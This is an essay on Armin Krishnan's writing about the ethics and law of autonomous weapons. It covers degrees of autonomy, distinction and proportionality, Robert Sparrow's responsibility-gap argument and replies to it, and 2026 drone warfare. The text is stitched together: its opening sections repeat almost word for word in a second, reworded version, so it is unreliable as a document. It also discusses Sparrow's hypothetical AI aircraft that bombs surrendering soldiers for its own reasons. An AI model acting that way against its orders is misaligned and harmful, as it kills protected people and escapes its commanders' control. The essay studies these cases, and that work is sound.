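# Armin Krishnan on the Ethics of Letting Machines Decide to Kill

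## Krishnan's question and what he means by an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A teleoperated weapon, such as the Predator drone, leaves that decision to a remote operator. Crude autonomous weapons are old; a sea mine, for example, needs nobody to set it off. The modern debate grew out of the spread of military robots after 2001. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Dabringer and his co-author John Canning count 167 unmanned aircraft in the American forces in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010. People still controlled nearly all of these machines, at least when the machines fired, but engineers were working towards machines that would need less control.

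Armin Krishnan, a security scholar, wrote one of the first books on what letting machines decide to kill would mean for the law and ethics of war. *Killer Robots* (Krishnan, 2009) goes from the history of military robots through machine intelligence to law, ethics and arms control. Its publisher summed up the book's outlook for buyers by saying that engineers would overcome the technical problems and that the greatest obstacles would probably be legal and ethical. Krishnan set out his views again in an interview for Dabringer's volume in 2010 and in a short essay, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, which E-IR published online on 27 May 2013, according to its *Author profile* of him. His emphasis changed between the interview and the essay.

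### From private armies to robots

Krishnan told Dabringer that he came to robots "more by accident than by design". He had trained in political philosophy and then took up the privatization of war, which interested him because the modern state rests on a monopoly of legitimate force. The American analyst Peter Singer had already written a book on private military firms that Krishnan admired, so he studied the defence industry's shift from selling hardware to selling services instead. This work led to a doctorate at the University of Salford in 2006 and a book, *War as Business*, in 2008, according to his curriculum vitae (Krishnan, 2019). He found that contractors mostly maintained and operated technology and rarely fought. Automation was one of the biggest trends in the sector.

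Krishnan at first thought little of military robots, because they seemed to offer almost nothing in the wars of the time, which were against guerrillas and terrorists. He changed his mind when he decided that new technology is so attractive to armies that they will acquire it first and find a purpose for it later. Military robots would therefore come whether or not they suited current wars.

Precision weapons had moved the operator far from danger, and robots could remove the danger to one side altogether. That raised the question of what justifies killing people when the killer's side risks and sacrifices nothing. Krishnan could see a war fought by robots as more humane or as war's "ultimate perversion", and in 2010 he admitted that he still had no final answer. The question does not strictly depend on autonomy, since a Predator crew on another continent is not at risk either, but with an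 autonomous weapon there is also nobody on the safe side who decides on the particular death.

Krishnan has since moved on to other subjects. He followed with a piece on robots and cyborgs in October 2013, then books on neuroscience in war and on what he calls, in *Fifth Generation Warfare*, the human domain. East Carolina University's *Dr. Armin Krishnan* lists him as an associate professor who previously directed its security studies programme for nine years, and his latest book as one on Havana Syndrome (2025). The last work on autonomous weapons in the university's records is a talk to a US Army special operations forum on 12 March 2019, which East Carolina University's *Armin Krishnan* lists under nearly the same title as his 2009 book. His published case therefore predates the drone war in Ukraine.

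### The rules of war

Krishnan judges these weapons by *jus in bello*, the moral and legal rules on how a war may be fought, whatever the reasons for fighting it. The rules bind both sides equally, so even a soldier defending his own country can break them.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target combatants and military objects but not civilians. A person's protection depends on their status and conduct, so applying the rule requires judging more than appearance. Uniformed medics and soldiers too badly wounded to fight are protected, but a man in ordinary clothes who is firing a rifle is not.

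Proportionality covers civilians whom an attack will harm without targeting them. The expected harm to them must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule permits some civilian deaths but sets no fixed limit on how many. A commander might lawfully accept a risk to bystanders to destroy a headquarters, but not the same risk to destroy a single truck.

### Three kinds of autonomy

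In his 2013 essay for E-IR, Krishnan used "autonomy" as engineers do, to mean a machine's capacity to carry out its core mission with little or no human supervision. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and he divided it into three kinds.

Krishnan's example of a weapon with a predetermined target is the cruise missile. People choose the target and program the course, and the missile then finds its own way and strikes. Krishnan saw no major ethical worry here, because a human being has already made the choice. For the same reason, such a missile is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definition, which depends on who selects the target. But he stretched the category to include a future micro-drone that would search for one particular person, recognise the face or the DNA, and kill. Unlike a missile flying to a set of coordinates, the micro-drone would have to identify its target,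 and it could mistake someone else for that person.

**Rule-based weapons**, which Krishnan called "dumb robots", use force only under conditions that programmers set, for example against objects with certain characteristics, within a certain area and in precisely defined circumstances. The Samsung Techwin SGR-1 seems to be such a weapon. Krishnan had described this stationary armed sentry robot in 2010 as already in South Korean service. He thought rule-based weapons can conform to the laws of war with the right safeguards. But they cannot adapt to a changed situation, and an enemy who works out their limits can defeat them.

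**Self-learning machines** improve by trial and error, and Krishnan reserved the phrase "true autonomy" for them. In 2013 he could cite no such weapon, only software that learned this way and forecasts of human-like machine intelligence by 2029 or sooner. He foresaw problems with control, since a machine that keeps learning may develop in ways its engineers never anticipated. He doubted that any military would want a weapon so unpredictable, let alone one intelligent enough to question orders.

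The distinction between rule-based and self-learning weapons has become less clear. Engineers now usually train target-recognition software on many images before launch. The software need not learn anything in flight, and an army can still restrict it to one area and one type of target. But no programmer specified what a tank looks like, and nobody can list in advance all the images the software will get wrong. Such a weapon follows fixed rules but still has some of the unpredictability that Krishnan feared in machines that learn.

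### Defence and attack

A contrast that cuts across the three kinds mattered more to Krishnan's practical conclusions. Highly automated defensive weapons, such as air and missile defences and smart mines, have existed since the early 1980s. They can identify a target and trigger themselves, but they lack mobility and endurance, recognise only a narrow set of targets, and need a person to switch them on, reload them and repair them. They also tend to be used where there are no civilians: along closed borders, on the high seas, in the deep sea or in outer space. Krishnan observed that few people have thought them more immoral than other weapons that do the same job.

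An offensive autonomous weapon would move through civilian areas with few limits on where it went, and misidentifying a target could result in a war crime. In 2013 Krishnan considered offensive roles very difficult for robots and "beyond the existing technological capabilities". But he expected machines to gradually take on such roles, moving from responding to an intrusion to searching a wide area and attacking first.

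The contrast conflates a weapon's purpose with its location, and most of the moral reassurance comes from the location. A sentry gun on a sealed border is tolerable largely because nobody innocent should be there. The same gun at a checkpoint in a town is still defensive, but the difficulty of distinguishing civilians from combatants returns. Krishnan partly acknowledged this in 2010, when he asked states to limit autonomous weapons to defensive roles and to use them only where they were unlikely to harm civilians.

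### Lawful weapons and lawful uses

Krishnan does not think that international law already forbids autonomous weapons. He relies on a distinction common among lawyers, between whether a weapon is lawful and whether a particular use of it is. Dabringer and Canning explain that under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. American military lawyers carry out a similar review, which includes the weapon's ability to distinguish lawful targets from protected people. A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) gives the example of a soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle, which is a lawful weapon.

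In Krishnan's view, autonomous weapons would be illegal in themselves only if they were "completely and inherently incapable" of complying with the customs of war. He granted in 2010 that existing ones could not generally tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, but they could still improve, and some uses might already be lawful. For example, a machine that can recognise a tank may be discriminating enough to use against an armoured column crossing uninhabited country.

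Krishnan cites David Isenberg's view that customary law requires a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force. Krishnan replies that armies have long used mines, which trigger themselves, and that nobody treated this as a war crime in itself. He also doubts that the phrase will keep its meaning. As fewer operators supervise more machines, the machines will act alone most of the time and people will step in only when there is a problem, but the army can still claim that a human is in the loop. This second argument seems to me stronger than the one about mines.

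## Krishnan's question and what he means by an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. With a teleoperated weapon, such as the Predator drone, a person makes that decision from a distance. Crude autonomous weapons such as sea mines, which need nobody to set them off, have existed for a long time. The modern debate grew out of the spread of military robots after 2001. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Dabringer and his co-author John Canning count 167 unmanned aircraft in the American forces in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010. People still controlled most of these machines, especially when the machines fired, but Canning and Dabringer expected a push towards weapons that would need less control.

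Armin Krishnan, a security scholar, wrote one of the first books on what this would mean for the law and ethics of war. *Killer Robots* (Krishnan, 2009) covers the history of military robots, machine intelligence, law, ethics and arms control. According to its publisher, the book's outlook was that engineers would overcome the technical problems and that the greatest obstacles would probably be legal and ethical. Krishnan returned to the subject in a 2010 interview for Dabringer's volume and in a short essay for E-IR, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, which went online on 27 May 2013 according to E-IR's *Author profile* of him. His emphasis changed between the interview and the essay.

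### From private armies to robots

Krishnan told Dabringer that he came to robots "more by accident than by design". He had trained in political philosophy and then took up the privatization of war, which interested him because the modern state rests on a monopoly of legitimate force. The American analyst Peter Singer had already written a book on private military firms that Krishnan admired, so Krishnan studied the defence industry's shift from selling hardware to selling services instead. His curriculum vitae lists the resulting doctorate at the University of Salford in 2006 and book, *War as Business*, in 2008 (Krishnan, 2019). He had found that contractors mostly maintained and operated technology and rarely fought, and that automation was one of the biggest trends in the sector.

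At first Krishnan thought little of military robots, because the wars of the time were against guerrillas and terrorists, and robots seemed to offer almost nothing there. He changed his mind because of the appeal of new technology, not the robots' performance. He decided that armies find new technology so attractive that they will acquire it first and find a purpose for it afterwards, so military robots would come whether or not they suited the wars at hand.

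Precision weapons had moved the operator far from danger, and robots could remove the danger to one side altogether. Krishnan asks what would then justify killing people, when the killer's side risks and sacrifices nothing. He could see such a war as more humane or as war's "ultimate perversion", and in 2010 he admitted that he still had no final answer. The question does not strictly depend on autonomy, since a Predator crew on another continent is not at risk either, but with an autonomous weapon nobody on the safe side even decides to kill the particular person.

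Krishnan has since moved on to other subjects. He published a piece on robots and cyborgs in October 2013, then books on neuroscience in war and on what he calls, in *Fifth Generation Warfare*, the human domain. East Carolina University's *Dr. Armin Krishnan* lists him as an associate professor and his latest book as one on Havana Syndrome (2025). His last work on autonomous weapons in the university's records is a talk to a US Army special operations forum on 12 March 2019, which the university's *Armin Krishnan* lists under nearly the same title as his 2009 book. His published argument therefore dates from before the drone war in Ukraine.

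### The rules of war

Krishnan judges these weapons by *jus in bello*, the moral and legal rules on how people may fight a war, whatever its cause. The rules bind both sides equally, so even a soldier defending his own country can break them.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim at combatants and military objects but not at civilians. Legal protection depends on a person's status and conduct, so applying the rule takes more than seeing the person clearly. A uniformed medic and a soldier too badly wounded to fight are protected, but a man in ordinary clothes who is firing a rifle is not.

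Under the rule of proportionality, the incidental harm an attack is expected to cause civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule permits some civilian deaths but sets no numerical limit. A commander might lawfully accept a risk to bystanders to destroy a headquarters, but not the same risk to destroy a single truck.

### Three kinds of autonomy

In his 2013 essay for E-IR, Krishnan used "autonomy" as engineers do, to mean a machine's capacity to carry out its core mission with little or no human supervision. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and he distinguished three kinds.

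The oldest weapons on it attack a predetermined target. His example is the cruise missile, which finds its own way to a target after people have chosen it and programmed the course. Krishnan saw no major ethical worry here, because a human has already chosen the target. For the same reason, such a missile is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, which depends on who selects the target. But he defined the category broadly, and also included a future micro-drone that would search for one particular person, recognise their face or DNA, and kill them. Unlike a missile flying to a set of coordinates, the micro-drone would have to identify the person, and it could be wrong.

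With rule-based weapons, programmers fix the conditions for using force. They might allow it only against objects with certain characteristics, within a certain area and in precisely defined circumstances. Krishnan called these weapons "dumb robots". The Samsung Techwin SGR-1, a stationary armed sentry robot that he had described in 2010 as already in South Korean service, seems to be a rule-based weapon. He thought such weapons could conform to the laws of war with the right safeguards. But they cannot adapt to a changed situation, and an enemy who works out their limits can defeat them.

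Krishnan reserved the phrase "true autonomy" for self-learning machines, which improve by trial and error. In 2013 he could cite no such weapon, only software that learned this way and forecasts of human-like machine intelligence by 2029 or sooner. He expected such machines to be hard to control, because a machine that keeps learning may develop in ways its engineers never anticipated. He doubted that any military would want such an unpredictable weapon, let alone one intelligent enough to question orders.

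The distinction between rule-based and self-learning weapons has become less clear. Engineers now usually train target-recognition software on large numbers of images before launch. The software does not need to learn in flight, and an army can still restrict the weapon to one area and one type of target. But no programmer specified what a tank looks like, and nobody can list in advance all the images the software will get wrong. Such a weapon follows fixed rules but still has some of the unpredictability that Krishnan feared in machines that learn.

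### Defence and attack

Krishnan's practical conclusions depend less on these kinds than on whether a weapon is defensive or offensive. Highly automated defensive weapons, such as air and missile defences and smart mines, have existed since the early 1980s. They can identify a target and trigger themselves, but they lack mobility and endurance, recognise only a narrow set of targets, and need a person to switch them on, reload and repair them. They also tend to be used where there are no civilians, such as along closed borders, on the high seas, in the deep sea or in outer space. Krishnan observed that few people have thought them more immoral than other weapons that do the same job.

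An offensive autonomous weapon could move with few limits through places where civilians live, and could cause a war crime by misidentifying its target. In 2013 Krishnan considered offensive roles very difficult for robots and "beyond the existing technological capabilities". But he expected machines to take on these roles gradually, starting with responding to intrusions and progressing to searching wide areas and attacking first.

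This contrast conflates a weapon's purpose with its location, and most of the moral reassurance comes from the location. A sentry gun on a sealed border is tolerable largely because no innocent people should be there. The same gun at a checkpoint in a town is still defensive, but the difficulty of telling civilians from combatants returns. Krishnan partly acknowledged this in 2010, when he asked states to limit autonomous weapons to defensive roles and added that armies should use them only where they were unlikely to harm civilians.

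### Lawful weapons, unlawful uses

Krishnan does not think that international law already forbids autonomous weapons. He starts from the distinction lawyers draw between whether a weapon is lawful and whether a particular use of it is lawful. Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, as Dabringer and Canning explain, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. American military lawyers conduct their own review, which includes the weapon's ability to tell lawful targets from protected people. A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) gives the example of a soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle, which is a lawful weapon used unlawfully.

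On this view, autonomous weapons would be illegal in themselves only if they were, in Krishnan's words, "completely and inherently incapable" of complying with the customs of war. He granted in 2010 that existing ones could not generally tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, but they might still be lawful in some settings. For example, a machine that can recognise a tank may be discriminating enough to use against an armoured column crossing uninhabited country. The machines might also improve.

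Krishnan cites David Isenberg for the stricter view that customary law requires a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force. Krishnan replies that armies have long used mines, which trigger themselves, and that nobody treated the use of automated weapons as a war crime in itself. This precedent is weaker than he suggests because, as he notes, the mines that remain lawful are the kinds meant for ships and vehicles, while treaty law has turned against those set off by a person walking. He argues more convincingly that as fewer operators oversee more machines, the machines will act alone most of the time and people will step in only when there is a problem, yet an army could still claim that a human was in the loop.

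The treaty position has changed little since. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Many states nonetheless support new law. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

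Krishnan called it "absurd" to demand that a lawful weapon be a hundred per cent accurate. He pointed out that in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, bad human decisions and flawed but legal conventional weapons killed large numbers of civilians, and argued that a machine that made fewer mistakes would be an improvement. This is a good reason not to require perfection, but Krishnan named no error rate that he would accept. A low average error rate could also hide serious faults. A machine might be better than soldiers at spotting tanks but far worse at recognising people who are surrendering, and every copy of it would have the same fault.

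Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which researchers at the company Vals AI asked leading AI systems to identify targets. The systems flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances. In one comparison, the researchers showed 14 systems the same AI-generated image twice, once as a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and once as a picture from a computer game. These were general-purpose models, not the software of any fielded weapon, so the test doesn't measure the performance of what armies now use. It does show that a system can be good at interpreting images and still fail to tell lawful targets from protected people and vehicles.

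Even if a machine passed every such test, Krishnan would not consider the matter settled, because, as he told Dabringer, many legal things are unethical. In 2010 he wanted the ethical debate to focus on fairness, though he conceded that the laws of war do not require a fair fight and that commanders do not want one. A flawless machine that killed only combatants could still produce a one-sided massacre. It could also leave people unsure who, if anyone, is morally responsible, a difficulty that philosophers call the responsibility gap. By 2013 he had shifted his focus, writing that armies could "of course" make autonomous weapons comply with ethical standards and that the real issue was what governments would do with them.

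### Attack drones in 2026

Six months before Krishnan described offensive roles as out of reach, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. Some of the predicted capability has arrived early. In September, McAuliffe (2026) reported in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine have both sent into combat drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves to the target. McAuliffe calls these drones semi-autonomous and says that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous ones "has not yet arrived", but thinks one with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

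Radio jamming is one reason for the hurry. Krishnan said in 2010 that the remote-controlled weapons of the Second World War failed partly because an enemy could easily cut the link to the operator. AI now helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, according to UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026). Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *Found – Hit* (2026), a report from Ukraine for Radio Svoboda, quotes a speaker as saying that the software can detect a target a kilometre away when the person may not see it at all.

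So Krishnan's judgement of 2013 no longer holds, although his forecast that autonomy would spread slowly from defence to attack does. He was also partly right about the form it would take. He expected advanced armies to prefer the cruise missile's kind of autonomy for attack, and a drone that completes its approach alone after an operator picks the target is close to that. But he was wrong to believe that machines with narrow, fixed abilities would achieve little on the offensive against a well-armed state, as opposed to "a group of ragtag guerrillas", because two well-armed states are now using drones with limited autonomy against each other.

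## Who is responsible when a machine kills wrongly

In *Killer Robots* (2007), published two years before Krishnan's book of the same name, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, calls it one of the most popular objections in principle to these weapons.

Sparrow imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The machine was working properly, had clear orders and recognised the surrender, but attacked for reasons of its own. Perhaps it calculated that guarding the prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and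 Sparrow asks whom we should charge when a machine does it.

His argument has two premises:

1. An army fights justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible, whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine.

It follows that using such a weapon is wrong, however well it performs in other respects.

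Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that if nobody answers for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the person died. In practice, courts also cannot enforce the rules of war if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He counts anti-personnel mines among them because nobody decides which person a mine will kill.

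### Programmer, officer and machine

Sparrow would blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

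The officer who sent the aircraft is the obvious candidate, and Sparrow accepts this answer for simpler weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire, for example, is responsible even if the shells land off target. But he thinks the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the choice without determining it. In a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow compared this with an officer whose soldiers commit a crime against orders. If the officer took all feasible steps to prevent the crime, the blame passes to the soldiers, but it cannot pass to a machine.

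Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. Dismantling a machine that cannot suffer would not punish it. If engineers ever built a machine whose suffering moved us as a person's does, it would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would risk an equally serious loss.

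Autonomous machines would therefore resemble child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but cannot be blamed for them. An army could still insist on punishing the officer. Sparrow grants that this would meet the obligation to the dead, but says it would be unjust to the officer. He concludes that these weapons are unfair either to their victims or to the person who must answer for them.

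In 2010 Sparrow said clearly that no existing robot came close to this kind of autonomy. If a weapon merely reacts to its surroundings, however sophisticated its computer, he said we should think of it as a landmine, and that responsibility usually rests with the people who placed, ordered or designed it. That fits poorly with his use of mines in 2007 as an example of weapons for which nobody takes responsibility. It also means that his argument does not directly condemn the drones now flying in Ukraine. For genuinely intelligent weapons, he now wanted strict liability, under which the commander answers for any deaths whether or not he was at fault. He still worried that this was unfair, but also that nobody would answer for the deaths otherwise.

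### Legal and moral responsibility

Krishnan was less troubled by the law, writing in his 2009 book that the legal problems "might be smaller than some critics of military robots believe" (quoted in Royakkers and Olsthoorn, *Lethal Military Robots*, 2018). In his view, the manufacturer is at fault if a robot strays outside its specified parameters, and the commander is at fault if someone uses it in circumstances that make its use illegal.

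A year later, he told Dabringer that the law still had to define this responsibility. Armed forces would need regulations restricting the use of autonomous weapons, and manufacturers would have to meet safety standards and specify each weapon's exact limitations. After a wrongful death, investigators could then check whether the commander had followed the regulations and whether the weapon had performed as the manufacturer guaranteed. Krishnan considered predictability the key to any safety standard, and said a government would be "grossly negligent" if it allowed an insufficiently reliable and predictable weapon to be deployed.

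Krishnan found moral responsibility much more complicated, because people would struggle to accept responsibility for actions that did not originate with them. Sparrow makes a similar argument, but he asks whether blaming the commander is fair, while Krishnan predicts that the commander will not accept the blame. This prediction does not establish a responsibility gap, because commanders may feel no guilt when they deserve blame, or feel terrible about accidents they could not have prevented, and the decision to deploy the weapon is their own. The prediction better supports Krishnan's worry about moral disengagement, the loss of guilt or compassion in people who no longer see a killing as their own act.

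### Four cases

Krishnan's legal scheme depends on two questions, whether the commander was at fault and whether the weapon was defective. There are four possible combinations.

| Commander | Weapon | Who answers under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| At fault | Performs as guaranteed | The commander |
| Not at fault | Defective | The manufacturer |
| At fault | Defective | Both, in unspecified shares |
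| Not at fault | Performs as guaranteed | Neither |

Suppose a weapon is designed to find and attack armoured vehicles. Regulations allow its use only where there is no civilian traffic, and the manufacturer guarantees that it will mistake a civilian vehicle for an armoured one at most once in a thousand times. If a commander releases it over a busy road, it will kill civilians even at that error rate, and the commander is responsible for their deaths.

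Under Krishnan's scheme, the manufacturer is responsible if the commander follows the regulations but a faulty sensor makes the weapon fire at everything that moves. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite an accident in South Africa in October 2007, when a robotic gun malfunctioned and fired five hundred explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and badly injuring fourteen. They also report that designers of military equipment are rarely held responsible for accidents caused by poor design, and that liability law differs between countries. Krishnan's scheme would therefore require a change in practice.

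When the manufacturer and the commander are both at fault, each can blame the other. The manufacturer can say its guarantee covered only permitted uses, and the commander can say a properly working weapon would not have killed the victims. Krishnan says the two could share responsibility but gives no rule for dividing it.

The scheme fails when neither the commander nor the manufacturer is at fault. Suppose a family drives a tractor into the area by mistake and the weapon misidentifies it as an armoured vehicle. The commander has followed the regulations, and the error is within the manufacturer's guarantee. A manufacturer could make such cases more common by specifying more limitations, since fewer deaths would then count as the result of a defect. Royakkers and Olsthoorn suggest that designers may have a duty not to supply a weapon with so serious a limitation, even if they disclose it.

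That leaves the government, which approved the weapon and accepted its error rate. Krishnan would call the government grossly negligent only if the weapon was not reliable enough, and a weapon that makes one error in a thousand may be very reliable. He was stricter in his 2009 book, where, according to Royakkers and Olsthoorn, he suggested that a state should abandon every robot of the type involved in an accident, and that keeping the weapon in service might be a war crime by the political leadership. Under this rule, politicians would answer for a second accident but not for the first. The rule is also hard to reconcile with his view that demanding perfect accuracy is absurd, since any imperfect weapon will eventually cause an accident if it is used enough.

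A better answer is that the government is responsible even if it is not guilty of anything. It chose to impose the risk, so it owes the victim's family an explanation and compensation. This is compatible with Krishnan's scheme, but he did not propose it.

### Would Krishnan allow Sparrow's machine?

At first sight, Krishnan's requirement of predictability forbids the aircraft in Sparrow's example, because Sparrow expects such machines to quickly become "somewhat unpredictable". A government that fielded one would be grossly negligent by Krishnan's standard, so someone would be responsible for the bombing after all.

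Sparrow can reply that an autonomous machine can also be reliable. He points out that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. Similarly, an aircraft that makes its own decision on every mission might bomb surrendering soldiers on only one mission in ten thousand, which could be a better record than human pilots have.

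Whether Krishnan would forbid this aircraft depends on what he means by "predictable", which he did not specify. If he means that the weapon has a low and stable error rate, the aircraft passes. If he means that engineers must know what it will do in each situation, it fails, but so might the trained recognition software in current drones, whose errors nobody can list in advance. The ambiguity matters for present weapons too, since Leveringhaus (2022), after surveying the main ethical objections, concluded that autonomous weapons' lack of predictability currently makes them problematic.

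*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* proposes judging a weapon's reliability for a given task and a particular user. This would suit Krishnan, who wanted regulations to restrict where armies use such weapons. A machine might be predictable enough against warships on the open sea but not against vehicles in a town. But restricting the location does not solve Sparrow's case, because a warship's crew can also surrender.

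### One person, many machines

Armies could avoid the problem by having a person approve each attack. Sparrow agreed that this would work in the short to medium term. When he contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan for a largely robotic force, the manager insisted that a person would always approve the use of lethal force.

Sparrow did not expect humans to stay in the loop permanently, and by 2010 he was calling the promise that they would a "politically expedient fiction". Combat, especially in the air, may come to require decisions faster than a person can make them. An enemy can also attack the communications link, as jamming in Ukraine has since shown. And once one country has weapons that do not wait for a person, its rivals will have a strong incentive to build their own.

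Krishnan thought that a human operator might remain but have little influence when supervising many machines. If one operator supervises twenty machines and each proposes an attack once a minute, the operator has three seconds per attack. That is enough time to press a button but not to work out whether the people on the screen are surrendering. Krishnan also asked how anyone could establish afterwards that a human had been in the loop. A log can record that the operator pressed the button, but not whether the operator had any grounds for approving the attack. Inspecting the weapon might not help either, because a software upgrade could make a Predator autonomous without any visible change.

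Responsibility can be hard to assign even when only one person and one machine are involved. Sparrow described software, then under development, that would show a fighter pilot which objects were probably friends and which were enemies. The pilot would still decide whether to fire, but would base that decision on the software's classification. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think we can no longer reasonably hold operators responsible if they only monitor a machine that really makes the decisions.

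Krishnan's scheme partly avoids this problem by holding the commander who deploys the weapon responsible, rather than the operator. But an army that insists a human was in the loop can blame the operator who had three seconds to decide.

### Replies to Sparrow

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept the comparison with child soldiers but deny that child soldiers create a responsibility gap. They grant that some other killings do. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993, nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, armed abducted children and sent them to kill, which nobody had done with Bulger's killers. Simpson and Müller therefore hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the deaths. In their view, an army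 that entrusts weapons to nearly autonomous machines is responsible in the same way.

Sparrow said in 2010 that a person who conscripts a child seems responsible for the conscription rather than for what the child does in battle. Simpson and Müller have the better argument when the wrongful killing was foreseeable, as it was with Kony. But it is harder to call an army negligent if its machine had an excellent record and nobody had reason to expect the crime.

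For rarer failures, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must have given the cost of making it safer and the harm it may do. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, a robot might kill one civilian for every hundred combatants even though its makers, users and regulators had all done their duty. Nobody would be blameworthy, but someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a known side effect. This addresses the case of the family on the tractor. It also adds a public authority that decides how many errors are acceptable, which Krishnan's scheme lacks.

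Simpson and Müller put two limits on the number the authority may choose. The robots must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. An example with twenty million people shows that the distribution of risk matters as well as the total number of deaths. Each person faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy reduces the expected deaths to 11, but only by making the risk five times higher for one million people, which seems unfair to them. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller compare robots that meet their conditions to this second policy, because the side using the robots escapes the risk of combat and enemy civilians also become safer.

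The comparison holds only if every group of civilians is safer. If the software is good at recognising most civilians but bad at recognising people in wheelchairs, for example, those people are in the position of the unlucky million. Simpson and Müller also acknowledge that robots might make governments more willing to go to war, which could cancel the benefit.

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead starts from the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility between people at different levels and limits what each of them may do. Schulzke argues that if autonomous weapons operate within it, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what the weapons do. This is more realistic than Sparrow's search for a single culprit, and it extends Krishnan's list upwards to politicians. But it works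 best when several people have each done something wrong, because there is no fault to share when everyone has acted properly. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, also relies on collective responsibility, but would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop and would allow, under restrictive conditions, some that a person supervises. Krishnan's doubts about supervision suggest that those conditions should include a limit on the number of machines per person.

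Champagne and Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think that this overcomes Sparrow's objection. If no officer is willing, the army should not use the weapon. The officer's consent makes punishment less unfair if it is freely given, but that is doubtful when refusing would end a career. Agreeing to take the blame for a massacre also doesn't mean that the officer committed it.

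*The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers Sparrow more directly, denying that AI is an agent at all and arguing that the commander keeps control because he could have chosen not to activate the weapon. This is convincing for existing weapons, which Sparrow compared to landmines, but less convincing for his imagined aircraft, because a commander can control whether it launches without controlling whom it bombs. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, makes a more useful distinction between systems that extend their users' will and systems to which users hand over their will. A weapon that acts without supervision can still extend its user's will, so responsibility depends partly on how people use it.

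Peter Königs gives a more radical response, accepting that the responsibility gap exists but denying that it is a problem. Champagne (2025) questions whether that position is tenable. On Sparrow's view it is clearly untenable, because his first premise makes responsibility a condition of fighting justly.

### Whether the law leaves a gap

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake is not a war crime. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that this applies equally to human soldiers, and that an accountability gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the comparison. Heller is right that, in the case of the family on the tractor, there might be no one to prosecute even if a human gunner had made the error. But a court can at least ask what a human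 gunner saw and intended, whereas with a machine it must ask what people knew when they designed or launched it, perhaps long before the attack.

Military law also holds commanders responsible for crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this rule will not work for autonomous weapons, even when the commander knows a weapon's documented capabilities, because a machine acting at high speed may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs. This is a serious problem for Krishnan's hope that commanders and manufacturers could divide legal responsibility, at least where he means criminal responsibility.

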